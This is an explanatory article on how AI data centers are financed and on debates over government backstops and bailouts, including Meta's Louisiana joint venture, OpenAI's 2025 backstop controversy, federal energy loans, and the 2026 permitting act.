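# Government backstops and rescues of overbuilt AI infrastructure

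## How AI data centers are financed and what a government backstop does

A government backstop for AI infrastructure is a promise to absorb some of the losses if a data center project or the company behind it fails. In a rescue, or bailout, the government steps in once a firm is already failing and spares the firm or its creditors losses they would otherwise bear. Governments have given such help to banks, carmakers, aircraft makers and the nuclear power industry. AI became a candidate for it in November 2025, when Sarah Friar, chief financial officer of the ChatGPT developer OpenAI, raised the idea of a federal backstop.

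The idea of a government backstop arose from a change in how AI infrastructure was financed. Until the autumn of 2025, the large technology companies mostly paid for it with cash from their older businesses, according to *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a report from the Open Markets Institute, an advocacy group that opposes any rescue. They then began to borrow on a large scale, which means their lenders can lose money too.

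### The financing chain

An AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic needs many specialized chips to train and run its models, and it rents much of that computing. Its supplier may be a hyperscaler, one of the largest cloud companies (usually Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle), or a neocloud, a newer company such as CoreWeave that rents out AI chips and often borrows against them. The supplier may lease the data center from a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), a separate legal entity set up to own one project and carry its debt.

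Several kinds of investors fund the SPV. *Structured Finance Is Playing a Key Role*, a guide to these deals by the law firm Skadden, describes private capital funds that take ownership stakes, banks that make project loans and insurers that buy very long-term debt. Much of the lending is private credit, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks or public bond markets. The money in those funds often comes from ordinary savers through retirement accounts, life insurance and pensions (Ramzanali 2026, *After the AI Crash*).

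Customers pay the developer, the developer pays the cloud company, the cloud company pays rent to the SPV, and the SPV pays its lenders. If customers pay less than expected, the contracts determine who absorbs the shortfall.

*Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (Bank for International Settlements, 2026) describes the common form. The hyperscaler takes a minority stake in the vehicle, signs long leases or an offtake agreement (a contract to buy the project's output, here computing capacity or power, for a set period), and may add guarantees. Most of the debt then stays off the hyperscaler's balance sheet. The paper calls this "shadow borrowing" because the obligations work much like debt, but accountants do not record them as debt.

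### Who owes what in Louisiana

Meta's Hyperion campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, is an example of this financing. Meta develops its own AI models and runs its own data centers, so the arrangement involves one fewer company than usual. In October 2025, Meta announced a joint venture with funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, a private-credit firm (Meta, 2025). The Blue Owl funds own 80% and Meta owns 20%, and each side must fund its share of about $27 billion in development costs. The Blue Owl funds put in about $7 billion in cash. Meta contributed land and half-finished construction, and took about $3 billion out of the venture.

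The venture, called Beignet, raised most of the money by selling bonds. The asset manager PIMCO bought some, and BlackRock bought more than $3 billion of them (Fortune, 2025).

Meta will rent the whole campus, but each lease initially runs for only four years, with options to extend to 20. Lenders would normally hesitate to finance a building meant to last for decades if the tenant could leave after four years. Meta therefore provided a residual value guarantee. If it ends or declines to renew a lease during the first 16 years, and certain conditions hold, it must pay the venture the difference between a set threshold and what the property is then worth. If, hypothetically, the threshold were $25 billion when Meta left and the campus were worth $10 billion, Meta would owe $15 billion.

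Meta quantified these promises in its quarterly report to 31 March 2026. The leases start in 2029 and commit it to about $12.31 billion of rent over the initial terms. The guarantee thresholds total about $28 billion and decline over time. Including its own investment and future funding, Meta put its maximum exposure to loss at $45.99 billion. That is well above the cost of the project because it counts both the rent and the full guarantee. Meta has recorded no liability for the guarantee because it judges that payment is not probable. Meta also seems to bear most of the construction risk. *META & Blue Owl JV*, an investor's blog post (findvalue23), says that Meta covers overruns beyond 105% of the budget and owes rent even if the buildings are late.

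So the bondholders lose money mainly if Meta cannot pay, if the conditions on the guarantee fail, or if the losses arise after year 16. Blue Owl's funds, as owners, would take losses before the bondholders. Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) reported that the guarantee was decisive in setting off a bidding war among lenders. Meta (2026) has since announced a similar venture with BlackRock for a $14 billion campus in El Paso, Texas, with $12.5 billion of debt and guarantee thresholds of about $13 billion.

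Meta's promise is a private backstop. Lenders can rely on it because Meta earned $26.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026. A neocloud, or an AI developer that still spends more cash than it takes in, cannot offer lenders a comparable promise, and a government guarantee would take the place of one.

The public already has some money at stake in Louisiana. In July 2026, Meta raised its planned investment in the whole site from $10 billion to $50 billion (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Meta reaches $50 billion investment in 5-gigawatt Louisiana data center*). *Meta再砸400亿美元，加码路易斯安那州数据中心* (李) lists a full exemption from state and local sales tax on servers, equipment and construction. It also lists a cut in local property tax of 60% if Meta creates 300 well-paid permanent jobs by 2032, or 80% if it creates 500. Meta has said it will pay for the power plants that the utility Entergy builds to serve the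 site, but *Who pays if Meta bails on $50B Richland Parish project?* (Alford and Jacobs, 2026) describes growing opposition ahead of a December 2026 vote by state regulators on Entergy's plan. If Meta left and its contract did not cover the remaining cost of the plants, other electricity customers could have to pay it, making them guarantors without their agreement.

### The size of the bill, and what "overbuilt" means

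In November 2025, J.P. Morgan analysts estimated that the AI build-out would need at least $5 trillion over five years, and perhaps $7 trillion. According to InvestmentNews' *AI’s $5T data-center boom will dip into every debt market, JPMorgan says* (2025), the largest part would come from the hyperscalers' own cash. Bonds from companies with strong credit ratings would supply about $1.5 trillion, riskier corporate debt about $150 billion, and securities backed by data centers up to $40 billion a year. That left a gap of $1.4 trillion, which the analysts thought private credit and governments could help cover.

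The $1.4 trillion estimate includes no figure for government funding, and private lenders could in principle supply all of it, so it is not a forecast of public spending, though it is sometimes quoted as one. Other published funding gaps are measured differently. Cleary Gottlieb's *Financing the Data Center Boom* cites a similar Morgan Stanley estimate of $1.5 trillion through 2028, but that figure counts all outside capital, including the ordinary bonds that J.P. Morgan had already subtracted.

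*What bubble?* (Estrada, 2026) reports that by June 2026 J.P. Morgan had raised its total through 2030 to $5.5 trillion and its estimate of the debt involved to $4.1 trillion. The bank expected the hyperscalers to spend more than $1.1 trillion in 2027 against operating cash flow of somewhat over $900 billion, so even the richest builders would need outside money. It also judged that the spending had been profitable so far.

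AI data center capacity is overbuilt when its expected lifetime revenue cannot repay its cost. J.P. Morgan put the annual revenue needed to justify the investment at $650 billion, and the consultancy Bain put it at $2 trillion. Ramzanali compares these figures with 2025 revenues of $13 billion at OpenAI and $4 billion at Anthropic. Those revenues were rising very fast, with both companies reporting annualized figures of about $19 billion by March 2026, and the hyperscalers earn AI revenue of their own. But the two estimates of the revenue needed differ by a factor of about three, which suggests how hard it is to say today whether the industry has overbuilt.

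An overbuilt data center can still be in use. For example, a facility might cost $10 billion and bring in $900 million a year, after power and staff, for eight years. It would earn $7.2 billion in total, $2.8 billion less than it cost. Nobody would gain by switching it off, because it would still make money every year. Its owner may go bankrupt, and the machines may keep running under a new owner.

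A company is illiquid when its assets are worth more than its debts but it cannot find the money to make a payment that is due now. It is insolvent when its assets are worth less than its debts. For example, a neocloud might owe $10 billion, with $1 billion due next week, when nervous lenders have stopped lending. If its assets are worth $12 billion, an emergency loan solves the problem and the lender gets repaid. If they are worth $7 billion, the same loan only delays a $3 billion loss, and a rescue only determines who bears it.

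Officials may not know which case they face, because the value of a data center depends on forecasts of demand for AI. In a panic, optimists and pessimists can reach opposite conclusions from the same accounts.

### The instruments

Governments can support a project in several ways, and each puts the loss in a different place.

| Instrument | What the government does | Who bears the loss if things go wrong |
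|---|---|---|
| Loan | Lends to the borrower directly | The public, for whatever the borrower cannot repay |
| Loan guarantee | Promises to repay a private lender if the borrower defaults | The public for the guaranteed part, the lender for any remainder |
| Offtake agreement | Contracts to buy computing capacity or power for a set period | Owners and lenders if the project never delivers; the public if it delivers capacity that nobody needs or that costs less elsewhere |
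| Tax credit | Reduces the owner's tax bill | Owners and lenders, though the public has usually spent the credit already |
| Equity stake | Buys shares in the company | The public, alongside other shareholders and before any lender |
| Warrant | Takes a right to buy shares later at a fixed price, usually as payment for other support | Nobody loses on the warrant itself, which simply expires worthless |
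| Purchase of assets | Buys chips, buildings or loans from the owner | The public for any later fall in value; the seller for any gap between cost and sale price |

Government equity stakes can help lenders more than guarantees do, even though they seem harsher on companies. Shareholders lose everything before lenders lose anything, so new public equity cushions existing creditors. Buying a failed data center rescues the seller if the government pays what the building originally cost, but not if it pays the market price.

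Offtake agreements can also work as backstops. Private companies already use them this way, and a government could too. Meta disclosed in the same quarterly report that it may have to buy up to $14.72 billion of cloud capacity over five years, an amount that shrinks if the supplier sells the capacity to others.

Warrants let taxpayers share in a recovery. When the US government guaranteed loans to the carmaker Chrysler under a 1979 law, it took warrants to buy Chrysler shares at $13. The share price later rose well above that, and the Treasury sold the warrants at a profit of $311.1 million, according to *Overt and Covert Bailouts* (Block, 1992).

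### Overt and covert bailouts

In that article, the legal scholar Cheryl Block defines a bailout as government help intended to keep a financially distressed enterprise from failing. A firm is in distress if it probably cannot meet its obligations in the near future, so both illiquid and insolvent firms can qualify. The help still counts as a bailout if the firm fails anyway. It also counts if the government makes a profit, because public money was at risk in the meantime.

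Overt bailouts usually take the form of direct assistance, loans or guarantees, as with Chrysler, the aircraft maker Lockheed and New York City in the 1970s. Covert bailouts achieve the same result less visibly, through a special tax break, relief from a costly regulation, or protection from foreign competitors. Block's examples include a 1983 tariff on imported motorcycles with engines over 700 cubic centimeters. The proclamation named no company, but only Harley-Davidson made such engines in the United States. Another example is the "failing firm" defense in antitrust law, which can allow a normally illegal merger because one of the companies is about to collapse. If a hyperscaler bought a failing AI developer under this defense, the purchase would be a covert bailout in Block's sense, even though the government would spend no public money.

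The same measure can be an incentive for one company and a bailout for another. Louisiana's tax exemptions for Meta are an incentive because Meta is not in distress. Identical exemptions would be a covert bailout if a state granted them to save a neocloud near bankruptcy.

Block also separates retrospective bailouts from prospective ones, which promise help before anyone needs it and are the kind a backstop most resembles. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required nuclear plant operators to carry the most private insurance they could buy, which was then $60 million. It added up to $500 million of federal cover for an accident and capped total liability at the sum of the two. Companies had told Congress they would not build reactors otherwise. Block counts the law as a prospective bailout, even though one of its stated aims was to encourage a new industry. This arguably stretches the word, since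 the firms had not yet failed. The same dispute would arise over a guarantee for new AI data centers.

### A guarantee in numbers

A simple example shows why companies want guarantees so much. All the figures here are illustrative.

A company plans a $10 billion data center. Without public help it can borrow 70% of the cost at 9% interest, and its shareholders, who supply the other 30%, expect a return of 15%. The average cost of its capital is

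0.70 × 9% + 0.30 × 15% = 10.8% a year.

Now the government guarantees the debt. Lenders face almost no risk, so they lend 90% of the cost and charge 5.5%. The average becomes

0.90 × 5.5% + 0.10 × 15% = 6.45% a year.

The difference, 4.35% of $10 billion, is $435 million a year. About $245 million of that comes from the lower interest rate on the original 70%. The other $190 million comes from replacing expensive shareholders' money with cheap debt. (The example is generous on one point: shareholders with only 10% in the project carry more risk for each dollar and would probably want more than 15%.)

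The risk hasn't gone away, though. Suppose the project has a 20% chance of default, and that after a default the government recovers 40% of what it pays out. Its expected loss is

20% × 60% × $9 billion = $1.08 billion,

before any fees it charges. That is an average over outcomes that look nothing like it. Four times in five the guarantee costs nothing, and the fifth time it costs $5.4 billion.

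The 70% starting point looks low compared with recent deals, in which loans cover more than 85% of project costs on average, according to Estrada. If the company could already borrow 85% of the cost at 9%, its capital would cost 9.9% and the guarantee would save it $345 million a year. A guarantee is worth less to the borrower when private credit is easier to get. This suggests that demand for public backing will peak when lenders pull back, which is also when the guarantee is most likely to cost the government money.

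### How the US budget records the cost

The United States used to record loan guarantees on a cash basis, so a guarantee showed no cost until the borrower defaulted. Under the Federal Credit Reform Act of 1990, an agency must now estimate every payment it expects to make and receive over the life of the loan, including defaults, recoveries and fees, and convert the total to present value using the interest rates on Treasury debt. The government records the result, called the credit subsidy cost, when the lender pays out the loan. Congress normally has to provide money for it in advance, unless the borrower pays it as a fee.

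In the example, if the default would come in year five and the Treasury rate is 4%, the expected loss of $1.08 billion is worth about $890 million today, or just under 10% of the loan. An upfront fee of 2%, or $180 million, would reduce the recorded cost to about $710 million. A program with a $710 million budget could therefore commit taxpayers to backing $9 billion of debt. Agencies revise their estimates every year, and if they expect larger losses than before, existing law provides the extra money without a new vote.

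Critics have long argued that this method understates the cost of guarantees. Defaults bunch together in recessions, when losses hurt most, and private lenders charge extra for that risk. In the example, lenders wanted 3.5 percentage points more without the guarantee, or $315 million a year on $9 billion. Discounting at Treasury rates leaves out that extra charge. Congress accepted this argument for the 2008 bank rescue fund and ordered an adjustment for market risk, but the ordinary rule still stands. Covert help is even harder to find in the accounts. Block (2010), in *Measuring the True Cost of Government Bailout*, called for budget accounting that would also cover rescues through the tax system and regulation.

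The recovery rate is the least reliable number in any such estimate for AI. Lenders have little record of failed AI data centers to learn from, and much of the cost goes into chips that age quickly. The $10 billion project might consist of $4 billion in buildings and power equipment and $6 billion in chips. If the buildings and power equipment later sell for 60% of their cost and the chips for 20%, the government gets back $3.6 billion, which matches the 40% recovery rate in the example. If newer chips have pushed the resale price of the old ones down to 5% of their cost, it gets back $2.7 billion, and the expected loss rises from $1.08 billion to $1.26 billion. A glut would lower the recovery rate because the same oversupply that causes the default also floods the market with used chips.

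How fast chips lose value is in dispute. Open Markets Institute says several hyperscalers write off their chips over five or six years but replace them every two or three, and cites an estimate by the investor Michael Burry that this will understate their costs by $176 billion over three years. A replaced chip may still have value, since it can do less demanding work. Meta's partners appear to have avoided the problem, because the $27 billion in Louisiana pays for buildings and for long-lived power, cooling and network equipment, and Meta's description of the venture's costs does not include the chips. A government that guaranteed a neocloud's chip-backed loans would hold much weaker collateral than Blue Owl's bondholders do.

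## The November 2025 backstop dispute and the public support given since

On 5 November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said at a Wall Street Journal event that the federal government could provide a guarantee that would let companies finance data center chips. When the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, she answered, "Exactly." Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) later quoted the exchange in a letter to OpenAI.

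### Three days of denials

Friar wrote on LinkedIn the same evening that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop for its infrastructure commitments, and that her use of the word "backstop" had "muddied the point".

On 6 November David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, posted that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He argued that the United States had at least five companies building the most advanced models, and that if one failed, others would take its place. He added that the administration did want to make permitting and power generation easier. Much of the public support since then has been help with permitting or power generation.

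OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted his own statement that day. He wrote that the company did not have or want government guarantees for its data centers, and that taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad business decisions. On 7 November the administration again denied that it was planning a rescue.

Altman did suggest that governments could build and own computing capacity as a national reserve, provided that the gains went to the government too. They might also contract to buy large amounts of computing power and decide how to use it.

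This is consistent with his objection to guarantees, since the public would get something for its money. But a purchase contract can protect lenders about as well as a guarantee. Suppose a government agreed to pay $1.3 billion a year, after running costs, for the whole output of a $10 billion data center for eight years. That is just enough to repay lenders who put up 70% of the cost at 9% interest. If the market value of the capacity then fell to $900 million a year, the lenders would lose nothing, and taxpayers would overpay by $400 million a year, or $3.2 billion over eight years.

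### What OpenAI had asked for

OpenAI had already asked the White House for help with the cost of data centers. On 27 October, nine days before Friar spoke, its chief global affairs officer, Christopher Lehane (2025), wrote to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. He argued that the United States needed 100 gigawatts of new power capacity a year to stay ahead of China in AI. He proposed different kinds of support for different companies, and accounts of the letter disagree largely because they do not distinguish between these proposals.

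Lehane wanted Congress to extend the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit to AI data centers, AI server production, chip suppliers and grid equipment, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025). The credit covers 35% of the cost of building a chip factory, and a company that owes no tax can take it as cash.

Lehane asked for loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers, along with grants and cost-sharing, to expand the supply of metals, chip materials and grid equipment such as transformers and cables. He suggested using the Energy Department's Loan Programs Office and the Defense Production Act, which lets the government finance production it considers vital to defense. He also sought federal financing for transmission lines and a national stockpile of raw materials.

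Altman's denial is accurate as worded, because Lehane's letter had not asked the government to guarantee data center debt. Friar went further than the letter by suggesting a guarantee for the chips. But Altman also wrote that OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees only for American chip factories, when Lehane had proposed them for a much wider group of manufacturers. Readers could also have wrongly concluded from Altman's statement that OpenAI wanted no public money for data centers.

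The tax credit could also have cost the public more than a guarantee. In the earlier example of a $10 billion data center, the government could expect to lose $1.08 billion by guaranteeing the debt. A 35% credit would cost $3.5 billion if the whole project qualified, or $1.4 billion if only the $4 billion of buildings and power equipment did. The government would pay this even if the project succeeded. However, the credit's cost would be fixed, whereas the guarantee could cost taxpayers $5.4 billion in a default.

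OpenAI rents much of its computing, so the credit would often have gone to the owner of the building, who might have passed some of it on through lower rent.

In the letter, Lehane asked for fewer binding rules as well as money. He wanted companies that work voluntarily with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, to be protected from state laws on the safety and security of advanced models. But his proposed "Classified Stargate" would have given the government more direct control over some capacity, because private investors and federal partners would have built secure data centers for defense and intelligence work.

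### Warren's two letters

Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote first to Sacks and Kratsios, in a letter that the committee published on 18 November (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). She asked what support the administration planned for AI companies, whether officials had discussed a backstop with them, and how taxpayers would share in any benefit. She wanted answers by 1 December. Sacks had not replied when she wrote to Altman on 28 January 2026.

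Her November letter overstated OpenAI's request. She wrote that the company had asked for guarantees or grants under the Defense Production Act that could prop up its investments in commercial data centers. Lehane had proposed this support for manufacturers and raw materials, so it could have helped OpenAI's data centers only by making supplies cheaper and more plentiful. She described the request more precisely in January.

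Warren also cited better evidence than the October letter. In March 2025, OpenAI had urged the White House to support companies "building AI infrastructure" with tax credits, loans and "other vehicles". That request does cover data center builders, and it is harder to reconcile with the November denials.

Her main argument in January was that Altman had ruled out guarantees for OpenAI but not for the industry. OpenAI's partners had borrowed almost $100 billion to build data centers for it. A guarantee for a supplier such as Oracle or CoreWeave would not formally be a guarantee for OpenAI, but it could pay for the same buildings. This seems right, because support for one company in the financing chain also supports the companies that depend on it.

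Warren's estimate of OpenAI's funding gap is weaker. She compared $1.4 trillion of spending commitments over eight years with $1.1 trillion of projected revenue from 2028 to 2033, which leaves $300 billion uncovered. She left out the $90 billion that OpenAI expected to earn in 2026 and 2027, which would reduce the gap to $210 billion. She also treated all revenue as available for these commitments, but OpenAI has staff and other costs to pay, so the gap could be much larger.

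Warren asked OpenAI which forms of aid it had requested and whether it would share any resulting gains with the public. She does not oppose such aid in general, and both letters call tax credits and loan guarantees important tools for supporting critical industries. Her complaint is about who takes the risk and who keeps the profit.

### What the government has provided

Since July 2025, federal support has mostly gone to power supply, or has come as lighter regulation.

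| Measure | Who benefits directly | Who carries the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14318 (July 2025) | Builders of large AI data centers and their suppliers, if an agency funds them | The public, for any loans, guarantees or purchase contracts |
| $1 billion loan for a Pennsylvania nuclear restart (November 2025) | Constellation, the plant's owner | The Treasury, if Constellation cannot repay |
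| $17.5 billion in loans for reactor components (June 2026) | The nuclear supply chain | The Treasury, if the borrowers cannot repay |
| $3.26 billion loan to AEP Texas (July 2026) | A utility that owns power lines | Its customers first, then the Treasury |
| Exemption for certain data center bonds (August 2026) | Companies that issue the bonds | Investors who buy them |
| Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (December 2026) | Energy developers, and data centers waiting for power | Nearby communities, and other electricity customers if data centers underpay |

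President Trump signed Executive Order 14318 more than three months before Sacks ruled out a bailout. It requires the Commerce Department to start an initiative to support large data center projects financially, with options including loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and offtake agreements. The order covers AI data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, and the energy equipment and chips that go into them.

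The order is the only one of the six measures that openly raises the possibility of a guarantee for a data center. It supplies no money, so the Commerce Department would need an existing funded program or a new law. Officials can reconcile the order with Sacks's promise by treating aid to a healthy project as investment policy. Block would probably call such a guarantee a prospective bailout.

The order also presumes, for environmental review, that the federal government does not substantially control a project if federal aid covers less than half the cost. A $10 billion data center could therefore receive $4.9 billion in federal aid and still count as a private project under that presumption.

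The Energy Department announced the Pennsylvania loan on 18 November 2025, the day Warren wrote to Sacks and Kratsios. It helps Constellation restart a reactor at Three Mile Island that closed in 2019. Microsoft had agreed in 2024 to buy the plant's power for 20 years, to match the electricity its data centers use. The loan is fairly safe for taxpayers because Constellation has this contract with a rich customer, as well as other income, but it is unclear why a profitable company needed a public loan. Microsoft signed before the loan existed, so Constellation probably kept much of the saving on interest.

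AEP Texas poses a different kind of risk. It charges regulated rates for the network it builds, so cheaper borrowing should hold those rates down. But utilities decide what to build partly from forecasts of data center demand. If the data centers are never built, some of the new lines could become stranded assets, meaning they can no longer earn back what was spent on them. Regulators could then let the utility recover the cost from its remaining customers, so households might pay for the unneeded lines even if the Treasury were repaid in full.

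The loans for reactor components are the largest of the three and depend most on what happens far in the future. Makers of large reactor parts need orders years before a plant produces power, and they have few other buyers if utilities abandon their plans. AI demand strengthens the case for new reactors, but the best reason for calling these loans energy policy is that the reactors could also serve homes, factories and electric cars for decades after a fall in AI spending.

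Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026), in *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, see the growing public role in financing as a slow injection of cash that would cushion AI companies in a crash. This is partly right, since cheaper and faster power raises the value of the data centers that use it. But the three loans total $21.8 billion, under 2% of the $1.4 trillion funding gap that J.P. Morgan estimated, and none of them pays for a data center or its chips. Constellation and AEP Texas were not in financial distress, so lending to them does not meet Block's definition of a bailout.

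### The exemption for data center bonds

In August 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, exempted certain data center bonds from key rules on securitization, in which a company bundles income such as rent or loan payments and sells bonds repaid from that income. Of the public support measures, this one is the most closely tied to AI finance, and it costs the government nothing up front.

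Congress tightened these rules after the 2008 financial crisis because banks had sold bonds backed by bad mortgages and kept little of the risk. One of the best-known rules requires the firm behind a deal to keep 5% of the credit risk, or $50 million on a $1 billion deal. Relief from such rules frees up money for more deals, but it can also give the firm less reason to be careful.

Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer argue that the exemption makes it easier to spread risky AI debt through the financial system. Their concern is plausible because insurers and retirement savers already supply much of the money. There is also a case for the exemption, because investors may find it easier to assess a data center bond backed by one building and one well-known tenant than a mortgage bond backed by thousands of loans they cannot inspect.

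The exemption does not oblige the government to pay anyone. But if it led insurers and pension funds to hold more of the debt, officials would face more political pressure to protect them if the debt failed.

### The market fall of November 2026

A year after the backstop dispute, market conditions were much worse for AI companies. Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections, and many of the winning candidates had promised to restrict data centers. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 5 November 2026 the S&P 500 index of large US companies fell 4.4% and the Nasdaq index entered a correction. A correction usually means a fall of at least 10% from a recent peak.

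The S&P 500 recovered part of its losses by the end of November. AP's *Wall Street ends month on first 2-day winning streak in weeks* (2026) reported that the index fell more than 11% below its record at the worst point and ended the month about 6% below it. AP also blamed the losses on high interest rates and old doubts about whether AI will earn enough to justify the investment.

Published figures for the S&P 500's fall over the whole month differ slightly. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026) gives about 2.6%, while *美股三大指数集体收涨 英伟达11月累跌超25%* (2026), from the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻, gives 3.1%. The latter also reports that the chipmaker Nvidia lost more than 25%, its worst month since April 2022. Some AI shares recovered quickly, and Anthropic, which had listed its shares that month, rose almost 16% on 30 November.

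Credit markets matter more than stock markets for a rescue, because a company can survive a low share price for years but may fail within weeks if it cannot refinance its debt. AI bonds had been falling since October, and data center debt fell most, according to The News International's *Huge divide comes undone as AI debt selloff starts* (2026). Investors were distinguishing companies with established profits from those that relied on future revenue.

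The strongest borrowers could still raise money, according to Goldman Sachs figures. *美股科技股重挫后，高盛称AI债务供给压力正在信用市场累积* (华尔街见闻, 2026) reports that the five hyperscalers sold $67 billion of bonds in about a week around the election. In early November, AI borrowers with strong credit ratings had to offer about 0.18 percentage points more interest than comparable existing bonds paid, compared with an average of about 0.08 points since the start of 2025. On a $10 billion bond, the extra 0.1 points comes to $10 million a year, which is trivial for a hyperscaler.

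But the same research also found that the five companies together had spent more on investment in the third quarter of 2026 than their operations brought in. They needed to borrow, and a neocloud without their profits would have had a harder time.

### The permitting act

Congress passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act within weeks of the sell-off. The Senate approved it on 19 November by 62 votes to 33, and the House on 1 December by 249 to 176. CBS News' *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump* (2026) reports that 46 House Democrats voted for it and 165 against. Trump signed it on 3 December, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026).

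The act speeds up permits for power lines, pipelines, solar farms and other energy projects. It also narrows environmental reviews, limits some litigation and makes it harder for a president to withdraw a permit, according to *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth* (Blum, 2026). Blum considers it a data center bill in practice because lack of power is the biggest obstacle to new AI infrastructure, although data centers are not the main subject of its text. Lehane's letter had asked for much of this, including faster environmental reviews and quicker approval of transmission lines.

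If a data center holds $6 billion of chips with a useful life of six years, each year it waits for electricity wastes about $1 billion of their value.

The White House's *President Trump Signs Landmark Permitting Reform to Cut Energy Bills* (2026) presented the act as a way to lower bills and build more. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI and opposes the build-out, called it a "backdoor bailout" in its *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026). The institute objected that the act overrides powers that states, local authorities and tribes use to hold technology companies to account.

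Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer make the fuller argument, using Block's idea of a covert bailout. They concede that the act's text does not make taxpayers pay to rescue AI companies, but they see the act as part of a wider loosening of rules that includes the SEC exemption. They also include the White House's 12 November call for agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents, which they say would protect AI developers from paying damages after hacks.

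"Bailout" describes the act poorly. Block's definition requires a distressed company, but the hyperscalers could still borrow tens of billions of dollars in a week. The bill also predated the sell-off. Four senators introduced it in September, after Congress had debated versions of permitting reform for decades.

The act might even hurt some of the weakest companies. A tariff protects a struggling manufacturer by keeping competitors out, but faster permits let competitors build. If computing capacity is already in surplus, a neocloud with expensive debt would face lower prices sooner. The critics have a stronger argument that the act reduces the public's bargaining power. A developer that can get power without first satisfying a state, a tribe or a court has less reason to accept their conditions.

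Supporters answer that the act makes data centers pay more, because federal regulators must require large ones to cover their electricity and the grid upgrades they need. *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) cites an estimate from the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, one of the sponsors, that data centers could contribute $55 billion to transmission costs over ten years, about $35 billion more than under existing policy. The amount matters to other electricity customers, but $5.5 billion a year is about 0.5% of what the hyperscalers expect to invest in 2027, and most of them would gladly pay that to get power sooner.

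Even this protection may shrink, because on 3 December, the day Trump signed the act, the Senate passed an amendment that would exempt data centers used mainly for internet access, telecommunications or related services. The environmental law group Earthjustice thinks the wording could cover all cloud services and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, though it calls the effect uncertain. Johnson (2026), in *Congress Is Fast-Tracking A New BAAJA Data-Center Loophole*, expects the House to vote around 8 December, and the amendment needs a two-thirds majority there. If it passes and regulators read it as broadly as Earthjustice fears, other customers could have to pay for grid upgrades that AI companies requested.

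## The case for public support on national-security grounds

Supporters of public funding for AI infrastructure compare large data centers to shipyards and chip plants. Governments often pay to keep those industries at home, even when foreign suppliers are cheaper, because the country might need them in a war or a trade dispute. They argue that data centers should be treated the same way because armed forces, intelligence agencies and major industries will depend on the AI systems that run in them.

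Friar turned to a version of this argument after the backlash in November 2025. According to Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (2025), she clarified that "American strength in technology will come from building real industrial capacity", and that government had to play its part alongside private companies.

### What private lenders leave out

Lenders judge a data center by how likely they are to be repaid. They earn nothing extra if it also helps the country withstand an embargo, so some projects may fail to get funding even though the country would be better off with them.

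Suppose a data center costs $10 billion and is worth $9.5 billion to its owners, plus another $1 billion to national defense. Private investors would turn it down, although its total value exceeds its cost by $500 million. A public contribution of a little over $500 million would get it built. But the $1 billion is hard to estimate reliably, because the defense benefit has no market price and the people who estimate it often want the project to go ahead.

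In 2025 the Institute for Progress, a think tank focused on science and technology policy, applied this reasoning to electricity. Investors avoid new kinds of power plant because they cannot predict the cost or the building time. The institute's example is NuScale, a designer of small nuclear reactors, which had agreed to sell power to a group of utilities in Utah. When its costs rose, NuScale asked for a price about 50% higher, the utilities refused, and the project collapsed. The institute concludes that the government should carry part of the cost if it wants companies to take such risks sooner than they otherwise would.

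The institute proposed "Special Compute Zones", where federal agencies would speed up permits and help finance power plants for AI training clusters of at least 5 gigawatts each, the output of several nuclear plants. In return, companies would have to protect their models against foreign spies. The public financing would go mainly to power generation, and the institute did not propose loan guarantees for chips.

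In May 2025, OpenAI (2025) urged the Energy Department to provide "capital and credit enhancement" for infrastructure. Credit enhancement means anything that reduces a lender's risk, and it can include a guarantee.

In his October 2025 letter, Lehane based his case on competition with China. He said China added 429 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024 while the United States added 51, and he called the difference an "electron gap". These figures measure electricity, not computing. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), reports that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing in 2025 and China had 14%. It also estimates that China made only 1–4% as many AI chips as the United States that year. American companies have chips but are waiting for the power to run them, while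 China has spare power and too few chips. The gap is a good reason to build power plants and lines faster, but it doesn't show that American data centers lack money.

### A security case against subsidies

Phillips-Robins and colleagues give the fullest account of why computing capacity is strategic, but they oppose subsidizing it. A government can tax, inspect and regulate a data center on its own soil. A country that rents its computing from abroad could lose access in a crisis, and it cannot stockpile AI services as it would oil. Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to together hold most of the world's capacity, with Canada, for example, supplying hydroelectric power and Australia supplying solar.

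Their objection to subsidies comes from a financial model of a 100-megawatt data center, in which a one-year delay costs an American facility about $550 million, or 5.5% of its lifetime value. Losing typical state tax breaks costs $338 million, and a 50% rise in electricity prices costs $221 million. They conclude that governments can help most by approving projects and connecting them to the grid sooner, and they see little reason to spend public money on an already lucrative industry. They make an exception for parts such as transformers and turbines, where loans or purchase contracts might help if a lack of investment is what holds back production. Lehane's request for aid to manufacturers fits this exception fairly well, but his request for a data center tax credit does not.

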